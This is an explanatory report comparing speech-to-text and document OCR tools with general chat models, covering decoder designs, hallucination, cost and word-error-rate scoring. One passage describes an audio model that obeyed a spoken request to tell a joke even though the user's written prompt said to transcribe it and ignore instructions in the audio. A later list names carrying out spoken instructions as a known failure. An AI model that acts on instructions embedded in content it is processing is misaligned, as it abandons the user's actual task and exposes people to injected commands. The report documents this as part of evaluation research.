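# Speech-to-text and document OCR compared with general chat models: accuracy, cost and practical usefulness

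## Speech recognisers, document readers and general chat models

Speech recognition, also called speech-to-text or automatic speech recognition (ASR), turns recorded or live speech into written words. It is used to caption video calls, transcribe dictated messages and produce the first draft of many doctors' notes. Document OCR (optical character recognition), also called document parsing, takes a scan or photograph of a page and returns the text, tables and formulas in the order a person would read them. The order matters because a program that reads straight across a two-column contract can get every character right and still produce nonsense.

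A dedicated model is one that a developer trains and sells for a single task, such as transcribing speech or reading documents. A general model takes text, images or audio and follows open-ended instructions, so it can summarise a report, write code or transcribe a recording. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT is a product built on general models, and it often uses more than one model. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that in the voice mode OpenAI released in July 2026, a model called GPT-Live holds the conversation and passes questions that need a web search or longer reasoning to GPT-5.5. Google's Gemini app for Mac uses a transcription model for dictation, so someone who talks to a chat assistant may be using a dedicated recogniser without knowing it.

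The EU's AI Act reserves certain duties for general-purpose models, which must be capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission gives speech transcription as an exception. A transcription model trained with ten times that much computing meets both criteria, because a transcript is language, but it is not general-purpose if transcribing is all it can do well. The guidelines are not binding, but their test is sensible because it depends on what a model can do rather than what its makers built it from.

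For most of its commercial life, speech recognition meant dictation software, which worked best for one person speaking carefully into a good microphone. Dragon Systems sold a program in 1990 that required a pause between words, and removed that requirement in a 1997 program. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a downloadable recogniser that could handle many languages and ordinary recordings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares recognisers under common conditions. By March 2026 it listed 86 systems from 26 organisations, and about a third of the open systems were derived from Whisper. New dedicated models came out every few weeks through 2025 and 2026, from specialist firms such as ElevenLabs and AssemblyAI and also from IBM, NVIDIA, Mistral, Alibaba, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, whose latest came out on 3 December 2026.

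### Four kinds of transcriber

Several of those companies are better known for general models, and that work influences how they build recognisers. The products on sale in late 2026 fall into roughly four groups.

The simplest case is a recogniser built from scratch, with no part that started out as a chat model. Whisper is one example. Cohere (2026), a company that mostly sells language models to businesses, released another in March 2026 after training it on half a million hours of audio paired with transcripts, in 14 languages. These recognisers have an encoder, which processes the sound, and a decoder, which writes the words. Cohere put more than 90 percent of its model's two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) into the encoder.

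Other developers use a finished language model as the decoder. NVIDIA's *What is the single most accurate open-source speech recognition model available* (2026) describes Canary Qwen 2.5B as a speech encoder joined to Qwen3-1.7B, a text model from Alibaba. Judging by the names, about two-thirds of Canary Qwen's parameters came from the text model. IBM's Granite Speech goes further, because the original Granite chat model still runs unchanged when the prompt contains no audio file. *Granite-speech* (Saon, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) explains that an audio file switches on a speech encoder, an adapter that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use, and a small set of extra weights. The IBM researchers describe Granite Speech as a language model with good transcription rather than a standalone recogniser, though they add that people can certainly use it as one.

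In the March 2026 results of Srivastav and colleagues, six of the ten systems with the lowest error rates on short English recordings used a language model as decoder. Cohere argues that using an existing language model makes a recogniser cheaper to train but slower to run. Cohere has a product to sell, but the leaderboard's timings are consistent with its claim about speed, since its model ran faster than every listed system with a language-model decoder. Recognisers built from scratch are not always faster, however. Whisper's large version ran at about the same speed as Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, which contains a language model.

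Companies whose main business is general models also offer transcription products. Google released Gemini 3.5 Transcribe in August 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* documentation says that the model is based on Gemini's audio understanding and places it between the large reasoning models and conventional speech-to-text. It converts audio to text, with optional speaker labels, and accepts a list of up to 1,000 unusual terms to watch for. Google's announcement, *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, adds that in the Mac app the model can pass a spoken request, such as one for an image, to other Gemini models. OpenAI's counterpart is narrower and cannot call other tools. According to OpenAI's *GPT Transcribe* page, it takes audio plus written hints about context, vocabulary and language, and returns a transcript.

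Some speech recognisers are built on general chat models. OpenAI's page for *GPT-4o Transcribe*, an earlier product, states that it "uses GPT-4o to transcribe audio". GPT-4o was then the general model behind ChatGPT. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026), a study of recognisers that contain language models, describes this approach as a trend and gives Qwen3-ASR as another example. Alibaba's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) confirms that Qwen3-ASR was built on Qwen3-Omni, a general model that handles audio. Qwen3-ASR therefore counts as both a recogniser with a language-model decoder and a transcription product from a general-model company.

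Finally, a user can give a recording to a general model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, instead of a specialised product, and type "transcribe this". The results are good enough that institutions offer the option. Brown University's *Comparing Speech-to-text Models* page describes a transcription service that lets users choose between Google's Gemini, Whisper and Qwen3-ASR. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of 3.1 Pro, came second in a comparison of transcribers, although Google had not trained it specifically for the task. Small general models can also transcribe speech, but less reliably. When Willison gave a 14-second voice memo to Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model that runs on a laptop, it transcribed "This right here" as "This front here".

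Some releases do not fit neatly into one category. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) presents a family of five variants from Alibaba. Four only transcribe, while the fifth, called Next, also answers questions about a recording, describes music and finds when a given sound occurs. Next is harder to classify under the Commission's test than the other four, and a buyer could easily think of all five as the same product.

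A small experiment that Willison ran in July 2025 gives another reason for caution about the labels. He recorded himself saying "Tell me a joke about a pelican" and sent the file to Voxtral Small, a Mistral model that accepts audio. It replied with a joke, even when he added a written instruction to transcribe the audio and ignore any instructions in it. He then sent the file to Mistral's transcription service, which ran the smaller Voxtral model from the same release, and got back the words he had spoken. The comparison is imperfect because the two models differed in size. But a lot of what a customer gets from a "dedicated" tool may come from how the company sets up a model for one job, more than from the model itself.

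By the definition given earlier, a model that a company trains and sells for transcription is dedicated, whatever components it contains, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a typed request is general. Granite Speech is a borderline case. The definition is workable, but it complicates any argument that narrow AI is a different and better technology, because when Canary Qwen beats a general model, the result is partly due to the general-purpose text model inside it.

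The distinction between specialised tools and general chat models is also unclear in document OCR. Many document readers are now vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Some of these are general-purpose, and some have been trained specifically for OCR.

### Three meanings of "outperform"

Many people who get little from chat assistants dictate messages or search scanned files every day, and some conclude that speech-to-text and document OCR outperform general chat models. That could mean at least three things, which a single example can distinguish. Suppose a journalist has recorded a one-hour interview with one guest and wants a transcript.

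The claim could mean that the dedicated model makes fewer errors. Testers usually measure this by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript that a person has checked. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed rates of 2.0 percent for Microsoft's dedicated MAI-Transcribe-2 and 2.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its high reasoning setting. The interview runs to about 9,000 words at 150 words a minute, so at those rates the journalist would get about 180 errors from MAI-Transcribe-2 and 250 from Gemini. The rates may be different for an interview in a café, because Artificial Analysis tests on speech addressed to voice assistants, speeches in the European Parliament and companies' earnings calls.

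It could also mean that the dedicated model delivers the same result faster and for less money. At the prices and speeds that Artificial Analysis lists, MAI-Transcribe-2 would transcribe the interview in about eleven seconds for ten cents, while Gemini 3.1 Pro would take six to seven minutes and cost $1.09. According to Microsoft's announcement, *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026), the newer model would take under six seconds for the same ten cents. The difference matters little for a single interview, but a broadcaster with 10,000 hours of tape would pay roughly $1,000 with either Microsoft model and $10,900 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some general models are cheaper but less accurate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small one, would transcribe the interview for about seven cents, with a higher error rate (3.4 percent).

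The claim could also be about net benefit in real work, meaning the time or money a tool saves after accounting for running it, checking its output, fixing errors and dealing with the consequences of any that were missed. The journalist would otherwise type out the interview by hand, which takes several hours, so almost any of these systems will save her something. How much depends on details that error rates and prices don't capture.

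Recording length is one limitation of speech recognisers. Google Cloud limits Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to 15 minutes of audio per file when the customer wants speaker labels. A customer with an hour-long interview would have to cut it into at least four pieces and then make sure each speaker has the same label in all of them. Artificial Analysis has to cut its recordings into pieces of about 30 seconds for Canary Qwen. Microsoft's VibeVoice-ASR accepts a full hour and labels the speakers, but when Willison tried it on a podcast, it counted the host as two people because the host had used a different voice for the introduction and the advertisements. Such an error can attribute a quotation to the wrong person even when every word is correct.

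Privacy can rule out a tool regardless of its accuracy. If the guest is a confidential source, the journalist may not want to upload the recording at all. Willison ran NVIDIA's Parakeet, a small dedicated recogniser, on his own Mac, and it transcribed a podcast of just over an hour in 53 seconds.

How she plans to use the transcript also matters. If she wants to quote the guest word for word, she will listen again to every passage she uses, so fifty fewer errors elsewhere in the text help her very little. If she only needs to know what the guest said about a merger, a general model can find and summarise the passage, and a slightly worse transcript does no harm as long as the summary is right.

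The best tool for the same interview can differ depending on whether it is judged by accuracy, cost or usefulness. A general chat model might make the fewest errors, cost ten times as much as a dedicated model, and still be the better choice for someone who needs a summary by noon. A dedicated model might make fewer errors and cost less but save no extra time, because checking its transcript takes just as long.

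Everyday versions of the claim often broaden the third meaning. Someone who says that dictation is useful and ChatGPT is not has probably never given the two the same recording. They are comparing dictation with whatever they tried the assistant on, perhaps emails, research or tax questions. Critics of chat assistants often have this wider comparison in mind. It is a reasonable comparison, but no test on shared audio can settle it. Documents also need a separate comparison, since a general model that does worse than a speech recogniser on audio may still do better than a document reader on a page.

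## How a speech recogniser turns sound into text

Suppose the journalist's guest takes four seconds to say "We called off the merger on Friday and told nobody." A microphone records this as a waveform, a list of air pressure measurements taken thousands of times a second. Whisper works with 16,000 measurements a second, so it receives the sentence as 64,000 numbers. It has to turn them into ten words, and nothing in the list marks where one word stops and the next begins.

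### From waveform to encoder

An "ee" differs from an "ah" in how much energy the voice has at low, middle and high pitches, which is hard to see in a waveform. Most recognisers therefore start by computing a spectrogram, a table of how strong the sound is in each band of pitch at each moment. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Whisper, describes a typical method. The software takes a window of 25 milliseconds, measures the energy in 80 bands, moves forward 10 milliseconds and repeats. The bands are narrower at low pitches, where human hearing is more discriminating. The guest's sentence becomes about 400 frames of 80 numbers each.

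The encoder is a neural network that turns these frames into a more useful description of the speech. In Whisper, its first layers combine neighbouring frames and halve their number, leaving 200 vectors (lists of numbers), one for every 20 milliseconds. Further layers then use self-attention to adjust each vector based on all the others. This context helps because the sound of a consonant depends on the vowels around it, and because the rest of the sentence can make it easy to guess a syllable hidden by a slammed door.

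The main alternative to Whisper's encoder is the Conformer, which combines self-attention with layers that process only a few neighbouring frames at a time, and is usually faster. Srivastav and colleagues compared recognisers whose decoders produce one word or part of a word at a time, and found that those with Conformer-type encoders ran on average 3.77 times as fast as those with Whisper's encoder.

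The decoder then has to match 200 vectors to ten words. The training data doesn't show how, since a transcript gives the words but not when each was spoken. A fixed rule such as one letter per ten frames fails because people talk at different speeds, and marking the letters by hand would take far too long. Decoders differ mainly in how they handle the missing timing.

### Labelling every frame

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gives every frame a label, which is either a letter or a "blank" that stands for nothing. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, explains the method with the word "cat" spread over six frames. To turn a labelling into text, the software first merges repeated labels and then deletes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, one labelling collapses like this:

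c c – a a t → c – a t → cat

The blank also makes double letters possible. The labels "h e l – l o" give "hello", but without the blank they collapse to "helo".

By Hannun's formula, 84 different labellings of six frames collapse to "cat". Nobody knows which one best fits the recording, so CTC adds up the probabilities of all of them:

p(Y | X) = Σ p₁(a₁ | X) × p₂(a₂ | X) × … × pₙ(aₙ | X)

Here X is the audio, Y is the text, and a₁ to aₙ are the labels of the n frames. The sum runs over every labelling that collapses to Y. Training adjusts the network to make this sum as large as possible for the correct transcript. For 100 frames and 50 letters there are around 10⁴⁰ labellings, far too many to add one by one, so the software makes the calculation quick by merging any two that have reached the same point in the text at the same frame.

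Adding up the probabilities of labellings that give the same text can change the answer. Suppose there are two frames, each with a probability of 0.4 for "a" and 0.6 for the blank. The likeliest single labelling is two blanks, at 0.36, which gives no text. But three labellings collapse to "a", and their combined probability is 0.64. A decoder that takes the top label in each frame will miss the "a". This shortcut works well for many purposes, according to Hannun, and a slower search that tracks several candidate texts corrects many of the misses.

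CTC's formula multiplies the frames' probabilities together, so the label chosen for one frame has no influence on the label chosen for another. Hannun gives the example of a speaker who says "triple A". Both "triple A" and "AAA" are good transcripts, and if the first letter is an A, the next should almost certainly be another A, but CTC cannot express that. CTC models learn relatively little about which words go together, so developers often add a separate language model to score the candidates. An advantage of this separation is that developers can swap in a new language model when moving from, say, chats between friends to customer-support calls.

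### Transducers

A transducer keeps the blank but also considers the text written so far. *Efficient Sequence Transduction by Jointly Predicting Tokens and Durations* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes its three parts. The encoder supplies the current frame, a prediction network summarises the text so far, and a joint network combines the two to choose the next token (a letter, a word or a piece of a word). In a transducer, the blank means "go to the next frame".

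*Label-Looping* (2024) gives an example in which a transducer outputs "CAT" over four frames as C – – A T – –, where each dash is a blank that ends the current frame. The transducer outputs C in the first frame, no letters in the second, both A and T in the third, and no letters in the fourth. CTC could not have output two letters in one frame.

Most of a transducer's steps produce blanks, especially during pauses, which wastes a lot of time. The token-and-duration transducer (TDT), which Xu and colleagues introduced, also predicts how many frames each token or blank covers and jumps that far ahead. Each of their frames covers 40 milliseconds, so a jump of eight frames skips about a third of a second. On a standard audiobook test, TDT cut decoding time from 256 seconds to 117 with almost the same error rate (2.11 percent against 2.14). On German audiobooks it was 2.82 times as fast. NVIDIA's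 Parakeet family includes both CTC and TDT models.

### Decoders that predict the next word

Whisper's decoder generates one token at a time instead of stepping through the audio frames. For each token, it uses all the encoder's vectors and the text it has generated so far. This is an attention decoder, which Radford and colleagues describe as a language model conditioned on audio. A few markers before the transcript specify the language, whether to transcribe or translate into English, and whether to include timestamps.

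OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio that it found online with transcripts. About 117,000 of those hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired speech in other languages with English translations. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a tutorial, calls this approach weak supervision, because nobody guarantees that the transcripts are accurate. OpenAI filtered out some of the worst transcripts, including those that other speech recognisers had probably produced, which it identified by signs such as text in all capitals or with no commas.

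Whisper's varied training data helped it transcribe different kinds of speech. Radford and colleagues compared it with a version of wav2vec 2.0, an earlier recogniser, trained to transcribe using audiobooks. Both had an error rate of 2.7 percent on clear audiobook recordings, but Whisper made 55 percent fewer errors on average on other kinds of speech. Many of the online transcripts in its training data named the speaker, so early versions also added speaker names, which were nearly always wrong. OpenAI corrected this by training them further on transcripts without names.

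Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows. It pads shorter recordings with silence and works through longer ones window by window, using its predicted timestamps to decide where the next window starts. An error in one window can therefore cause errors in the next. OpenAI's software has several safeguards against this. For example, it transcribes a window again with more randomness if the text compresses too well, which is a sign of repetition. Together, the safeguards reduced the average error rate on seven collections of long recordings from 11.0 to 10.0 percent.

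A language-model decoder also writes one token at a time. The difficulty is getting sound into a model built for text. According to *Voxtral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first speech models, half an hour of audio at 50 vectors a second would take 90,000 places in the language model's input. Mistral's adapter therefore reduces every four vectors to one, so the guest's sentence takes 50 places instead of 200. When Mistral tried halving the number of vectors again, the error rate in French rose by more than a percentage point.

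Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, a technical account from 1 December 2026, describes a current recogniser whose encoder, adapter and decoder follow the 2025 design. The Mini version's decoder started as Ministral 3B, and the Small version's as Mistral Small 4, a general model with 119 billion parameters. Mistral found that a larger text model gave better results on the names of medicines, places and well-known people, as one would expect if the decoder's general knowledge helps it choose between similar-sounding names.

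The decoder receives the audio vectors first, then any special vocabulary the customer has supplied, then a marker that means "repeat what was said" and optional markers for requesting the language, times or speaker labels. The transcript follows these. Mistral trained the model in four phases. The first and longest used a wide variety of audio, and the second doubled the length of input the model could handle. The third used only high-quality examples and gradually reduced the size of the training adjustments. The fourth corrected specific faults by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

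Mistral's 2025 chat models learned from two patterns, speech followed by its transcript and speech followed by whatever text came next, with a marker such as "repeat" to distinguish them. Mistral then trained the models to answer spoken requests. The "repeat" marker may explain why Voxtral Small told Willison a joke instead of transcribing his request for one. Mistral's separate Voxtral Mini Transcribe model and Voxtral Transcribe 3 use only the first pattern.

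### When the text loses touch with the sound

These designs seem to allow different mistakes. A CTC decoder must account for every frame and cannot output more tokens than there are frames, so its errors should mostly be misspellings and near misses. A transducer could in principle get stuck on one frame and keep outputting tokens, because the basic algorithm doesn't limit tokens per frame. An attention or language-model decoder can base its next word mostly on its own previous words, so it may continue producing fluent text that nothing in the audio supports.

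Some experiments support this reasoning. In *OWSM-CTC* (2024), Whisper and another model with an attention decoder tended to produce text that looked meaningful when given random noise, while a CTC model produced mostly punctuation marks. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) played short clips of city noise to two recognisers. Whisper's large version wrote something for nearly every clip, and a CTC model did so for about one in seven. Most of Whisper's additions were minor, however, and more than half the clips produced just the word "so".

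Language-model decoders can fail in a similar way. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) examined a recogniser built on a very small language model. When it produced words that weren't spoken, its attention was almost entirely on the text rather than the audio. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) describes a related problem that Mistral had while training a live version of Voxtral. The numbers representing text kept growing while those representing audio shrank, and the model stopped using the audio. Mistral fixed this by adding a penalty to the training.

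Language-model decoders can also make mistakes that would be strange in a CTC model. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists several, including translating speech instead of transcribing it, carrying out a spoken instruction and leaving out long stretches of speech.

Recognisers that rely more on a language model do not always invent more words. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine recognisers on recordings with parts blanked out. Whisper got stuck in loops, and repetition accounted for 86 percent of the nearly 52,000 words it added. Recognisers with language-model decoders added 38 times fewer words and hardly ever repeated themselves. The exception was IBM's Granite Speech, which also looped. Its adapter compresses the audio heavily, and Ginjala and colleagues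 conclude that how a recogniser handles audio matters more than the size of its language model.

The CTC model in that test, a version of wav2vec 2.0, made more errors than Alibaba's larger Qwen3-ASR, partly because it has no language model. With 30 percent of the audio missing, its error rate on one set of recordings was 58.9 percent, against 33.9 percent for Qwen3-ASR. Some of that gap comes from training, because the CTC model had learned to transcribe from audiobooks and already had an error rate of 32 percent on the undamaged recordings.

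Frame-by-frame designs can also produce text that doesn't match the audio. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of bypassing individual encoder blocks in a CTC model and a transducer. Bypassing a middle block made little difference, but bypassing the last one ruined the output for nearly every recording. Because the damage was deliberate, the experiment is little guide to how often such failures happen in use, but it does show that a frame-by-frame decoder is only as reliable as the encoder that feeds it.

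Training can also remove much of the problem without changing the design. Wang and colleagues found that 3 of the 20 attention heads in Whisper's decoder (units that determine which information it uses) caused most of the text it produced from noise. After they retrained only those three heads on 105 hours of noise with empty transcripts, Whisper produced text from noise about as rarely as the CTC model, and its error rate on clear speech rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. On this evidence, a next-word decoder is more prone to writing text that the audio doesn't support, but a buyer can't predict how a particular product will behave from its decoder type alone.

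### Accuracy against speed

The choice of decoder has a clearer effect on speed. CTC can label all the frames at once, while an attention or language-model decoder has to finish each token before starting the next. Srivastav and colleagues measured the difference by running open models on the same type of graphics processor. The table gives some of their March 2026 results for short English recordings. The speed factor is how many seconds of audio a model transcribes per second of computing.

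| Model | Decoder | Word error rate | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | Attention | 5.42% | 525 |
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | Language model | 5.63% | 418 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | Token-and-duration transducer | 6.05% | 3,390 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 7.40% | 2,730 |
| Whisper large v3 | Attention | 7.44% | 146 |

Canary Qwen and the two Parakeet models are the fairest to compare because they share a type of encoder. At these error rates, Canary Qwen would make about 510 errors in a 9,000-word interview and Parakeet CTC about 670. Canary Qwen would take nine seconds to transcribe an hour of short clips, and Parakeet CTC just over one second. For a single interview, 160 fewer errors are worth the extra eight seconds, but an archive of 100,000 hours would occupy one processor for ten days with Canary Qwen and a day and a half with Parakeet CTC.

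Faster models are not always less accurate, however. Parakeet TDT is faster and more accurate than Parakeet CTC, despite having about half as many parameters. Its accuracy is within half a percentage point of Canary Qwen's, and it runs eight times as fast. Whisper is the slowest model in the table and no more accurate than the others, though it covers 99 languages, while three of the others cover only English.

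The language-model decoder was more accurate on short clips, but not on long recordings like the journalist's. On long recordings, Srivastav and colleagues measured Canary Qwen at 16 times real time with an error rate of 11.2 percent, while a newer Parakeet TDT ran at 1,000 times real time with an error rate of 10.7 percent.

### What a transcription product adds

A journalist may want to click on a quotation and hear it, which requires a time for each word in the transcript. CTC models and transducers provide rough times as a by-product, because they assign each token to a frame of audio. Whisper has to predict times as extra tokens, in steps of 20 milliseconds, and it marks the start and end of each caption rather than each word.

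She also needs diarization, which means working out who said what. Some products use a separate program for this, but Voxtral Transcribe 3 writes speaker labels and times into the transcript itself. Overlapping speech remains a problem. Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 2* announcement warned that the previous version usually transcribed only one of the voices. Mistral's *Voxtral 3* announcement reports error rates for meetings and phone calls that also count words credited to the wrong speaker. They ranged from 18.4 percent for Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 to 38.4 percent for Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. Mistral ran these tests itself, but even its best figure is several times the usual error rate for words alone.

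Custom vocabulary helps with names that the model would otherwise misspell. The previous Voxtral accepted up to 100 words or phrases. Voxtral Transcribe 3 also accepts background information in ordinary sentences, so the journalist could explain which companies are merging. The decoder can use this information because it started as a text model.

Live captions and voice assistants need streaming, which means transcribing while the person is still talking. An ordinary encoder uses later sounds to interpret earlier ones, but a streaming encoder cannot. *Voxtral Realtime* describes a model that produces one token for every 80 milliseconds of audio. The token is only a padding marker, which the user never sees, until the model has received a whole word and a set delay has passed.

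Mistral varied the delay during training, so customers can choose one between 80 milliseconds and 2.4 seconds. On a test in 13 languages, the error rate fell from 10.8 percent with a delay of about a quarter of a second to 8.7 percent with half a second and 6.7 percent with 2.4 seconds. Mistral's model for finished recordings had an error rate of 5.9 percent. The live version of Voxtral Transcribe 3 also predicts when a speaker has finished, so that a voice assistant can reply at the right time. A silence timer would interrupt speakers every time they paused to think.

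## How transcripts are scored, and what the scores miss

Most of the error rates given so far for speech are word error rates (WER). The formula is short:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word and an insertion is an extra one.

To count errors, the scoring software first matches the words of the transcript to the words of the reference, using the alignment that needs the fewest edits. Matching them by position would fail, because one missing word would put every later word out of step. To find the best alignment, the software fills in a grid with the reference along one side and the transcript along the other. Each cell holds the smallest number of edits that reconciles the two texts up to that point, which the software works out from neighbouring cells it has already filled, and the last cell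 holds the total.

Suppose a doctor dictates "Do not give fifteen milligrams", and two recognisers each make a mess of it.

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Do | not | give | | | fifteen | milligrams |
| Transcript A | Do | – | give | | | fifty | milligrams |
| Transcript B | Do | not | give | him | the | fifteen | milligrams |

Transcript A has one deletion and one substitution, and Transcript B has two insertions. The reference has five words, so both score 40 percent. Transcript B is clumsy but harmless, whereas a nurse who followed Transcript A would give more than three times the dose the doctor had ruled out.

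WER gives all three kinds of error the same weight. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) illustrates this with three different transcripts that all score 25 percent. WER also ignores how errors are spread. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), who tested eleven live dictation systems in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, point out that a WER of 9 percent on a message of eleven equal sentences could mean one wrong word in every eleven, or one whole sentence missing from an otherwise perfect text. A reader may spot the wrong words but would see no sign of the missing sentence. In their tests on messages read aloud in a quiet room, Whisper and AssemblyAI's Universal-3.6 Pro had nearly identical WERs (8.3 and 8.2 percent), but Whisper left out more words and Universal-3.6 Pro added more.

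### What normalisation forgives

Before comparing a transcript with the reference, scoring software normalises both texts. It removes differences in spelling, punctuation and number format, so that writing "25" for "twenty-five" doesn't count as an error. The normaliser OpenAI wrote for Whisper has become the usual starting point for English. It puts everything in lower case, deletes punctuation and fillers such as "um", expands "won't" to "will not", turns number words into digits and converts variants such as "colour" and "color" to one spelling.

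Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* adds many rules of its own. It treats "gmail dot com" as equal to "gmail.com", "negative twelve percent" as equal to "-12%", and "Mateo" as equal to "Matteo". It still counts an error if a transcript drops the dollar sign from "$50" or the leading zero from an account number. If a speaker says "twelve million" twice, the software keeps the two figures separate instead of adding them together. Under these rules, "15 milligrams" would match the doctor's "fifteen milligrams", but "50 milligrams" would still be wrong.

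Normalisation is fair to the recogniser, but it makes the score a poor guide to how much editing a transcript needs. Someone dictating an email receives the text before normalisation and has to fix the commas. When Mansoor and colleagues also scored capital letters and punctuation, error rates on quiet English rose from 3.9–13.6 percent to 8.8–22.8 percent. Systems also varied a lot in how they wrote numbers. Where the script had digits, Qwen3-ASR wrote words 68 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe 45 percent. When Mansoor and colleagues applied Whisper's normaliser, every system's error rate on quiet English fell by 1.0 to 3.8 points but the order stayed almost the same, so a normalised score is still a reasonable guide to which system recognises speech most accurately.

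### Mistakes and choices in the reference

The formula assumes that the reference is right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) reports errors that the company's staff found when they checked the reference transcripts of two widely used public test sets, VoxPopuli (speeches in the European Parliament) and Earnings22 (companies' earnings calls). One VoxPopuli reference omits "Thank you" from a speaker's opening "Thank you Mr President", and another has "third counties" instead of "third countries". A recogniser that transcribed these words correctly lost points.

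Correcting the reference transcripts lowered the average model's WER by 3.5 points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 points on Earnings22. The top two models on the revised test scored 2.3 and 2.9 percent overall, so the reference errors had changed the average score by several times the gap between those two models. The effect varied by model, and on VoxPopuli WER fell by 5.1 points for Whisper's large version but rose by 1.4 points for Google's Chirp 2. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain Chirp 2's result, but a model that had learned to reproduce the mistakes would behave this way.

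Artificial Analysis dropped a third set, the AMI recordings of meetings, because it had so many doubtful passages that correcting it would have required too many judgement calls. The other two sets also required some judgement calls. The reviewers kept repeated words ("the the"), deleted fragments ("evac-" before "evacuate") and did not correct speakers' grammar.

Competent transcribers make these choices differently. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) compared four human transcripts of the same ten hours of African American English. The transcripts differed by roughly 10 to 20 percent when scored against one another, more than many recognisers' published error rates. Only some transcribers kept every hesitation, and some changed the speakers' grammar to standard English.

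*Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) isolates the effect of tidying a transcript. Its verbatim and cleaned-up references contain the same content words but differ by 3.7 percent on TED talks and 12.1 percent on the AMI meetings. A recogniser that produced a perfect cleaned-up transcript of the meetings would therefore have an error rate of about 12 percent when scored against the verbatim reference. On the TED talks, Whisper's error rate was 5.7 or 7.3 percent, depending only on the reference used.

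The choice of reference can change which transcript scores better. Mansoor and colleagues gave each of their 106 English messages two references, one with the script and one with the words the reader actually said, including slips and self-corrections. On the quiet recordings, Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe scored 6.9 percent against the script in its default mode and 3.9 percent in a "Smart" mode that removes slips. Against the spoken words, the default mode scored 3.7 percent and Smart 4.6 percent, although that second gap is small enough to be chance. Smart suits someone dictating an email, who wants the intended message, but not a journalist who needs an exact quotation.

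One remedy is to accept more than one transcription. *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (2024) merges a verbatim and a tidied transcript into a single reference and accepts either version where they differ. It also reports a separate error rate for passages where the two transcripts agree. In *asr_eval* (2026), extra training improved a medium-sized Whisper model's error rate on the original test labels by around 3 percent. The improvement disappeared when the researchers relabelled 500 test clips by hand to allow every acceptable variant, so the model had apparently learned only the dataset's labelling conventions.

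### The two main rankings

Two public rankings supply most of the figures that developers quote. Hugging Face launched the larger one, the Open ASR Leaderboard, in 2023. It draws on 12 datasets and has separate tables for short English clips, long English recordings and five other European languages. Developers submit a script that runs their model, and the maintainers rerun it before publishing a score. The reruns and public scripts are a useful safeguard because NVIDIA, which made 18 of the 86 systems listed in March 2026, also employs some of the leaderboard's authors.

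The short English table uses eight test sets: audiobooks (two sets), TED talks, meetings, parliamentary speeches, two kinds of financial call, and a mixture of podcasts, YouTube and audiobooks. Srivastav and colleagues rank systems by their unweighted average score across the sets, so three hours of TED talks count for as much as 100 hours of financial meetings.

AA-WER, from Artificial Analysis, is a smaller benchmark that uses about eight hours of English and tests products through the same interfaces that customers use. The corrected versions of VoxPopuli and Earnings22 each make up a quarter of the score. The other half comes from AA-AgentTalk, a private set of clips that resemble requests to voice assistants and call centres. Participants with accents from 17 groups read scripted prompts into their own phones and laptops, sometimes quickly, quietly or while yawning. The company kept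 469 of about 1,300 recordings and checked every transcript by hand. About 30 percent of the clips have background noise. Where a model accepts written instructions, Artificial Analysis asks it to transcribe word for word, which gives general models a fair chance of matching a verbatim reference.

The test has limits that the overall score doesn't show. People make fewer false starts and interruptions when reading a prompt aloud than when talking. A quarter of the score comes from only six Earnings22 calls, so one difficult speaker could noticeably affect that part. The company also revised its normaliser in April and May 2026, so part of any improvement since February may come from more lenient scoring.

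The two rankings give very different numbers for the same product. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 scored 5.83 percent on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026 and 2.3 percent on AA-WER in February. The order of products can also change. Mistral's Voxtral Small came third on AA-WER, ahead of NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT v3, but Parakeet was ahead on the Open ASR Leaderboard. A WER is only meaningful alongside the name of the test, and developers' figures from different tests can't usefully be compared.

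### Contamination and fitting to the test

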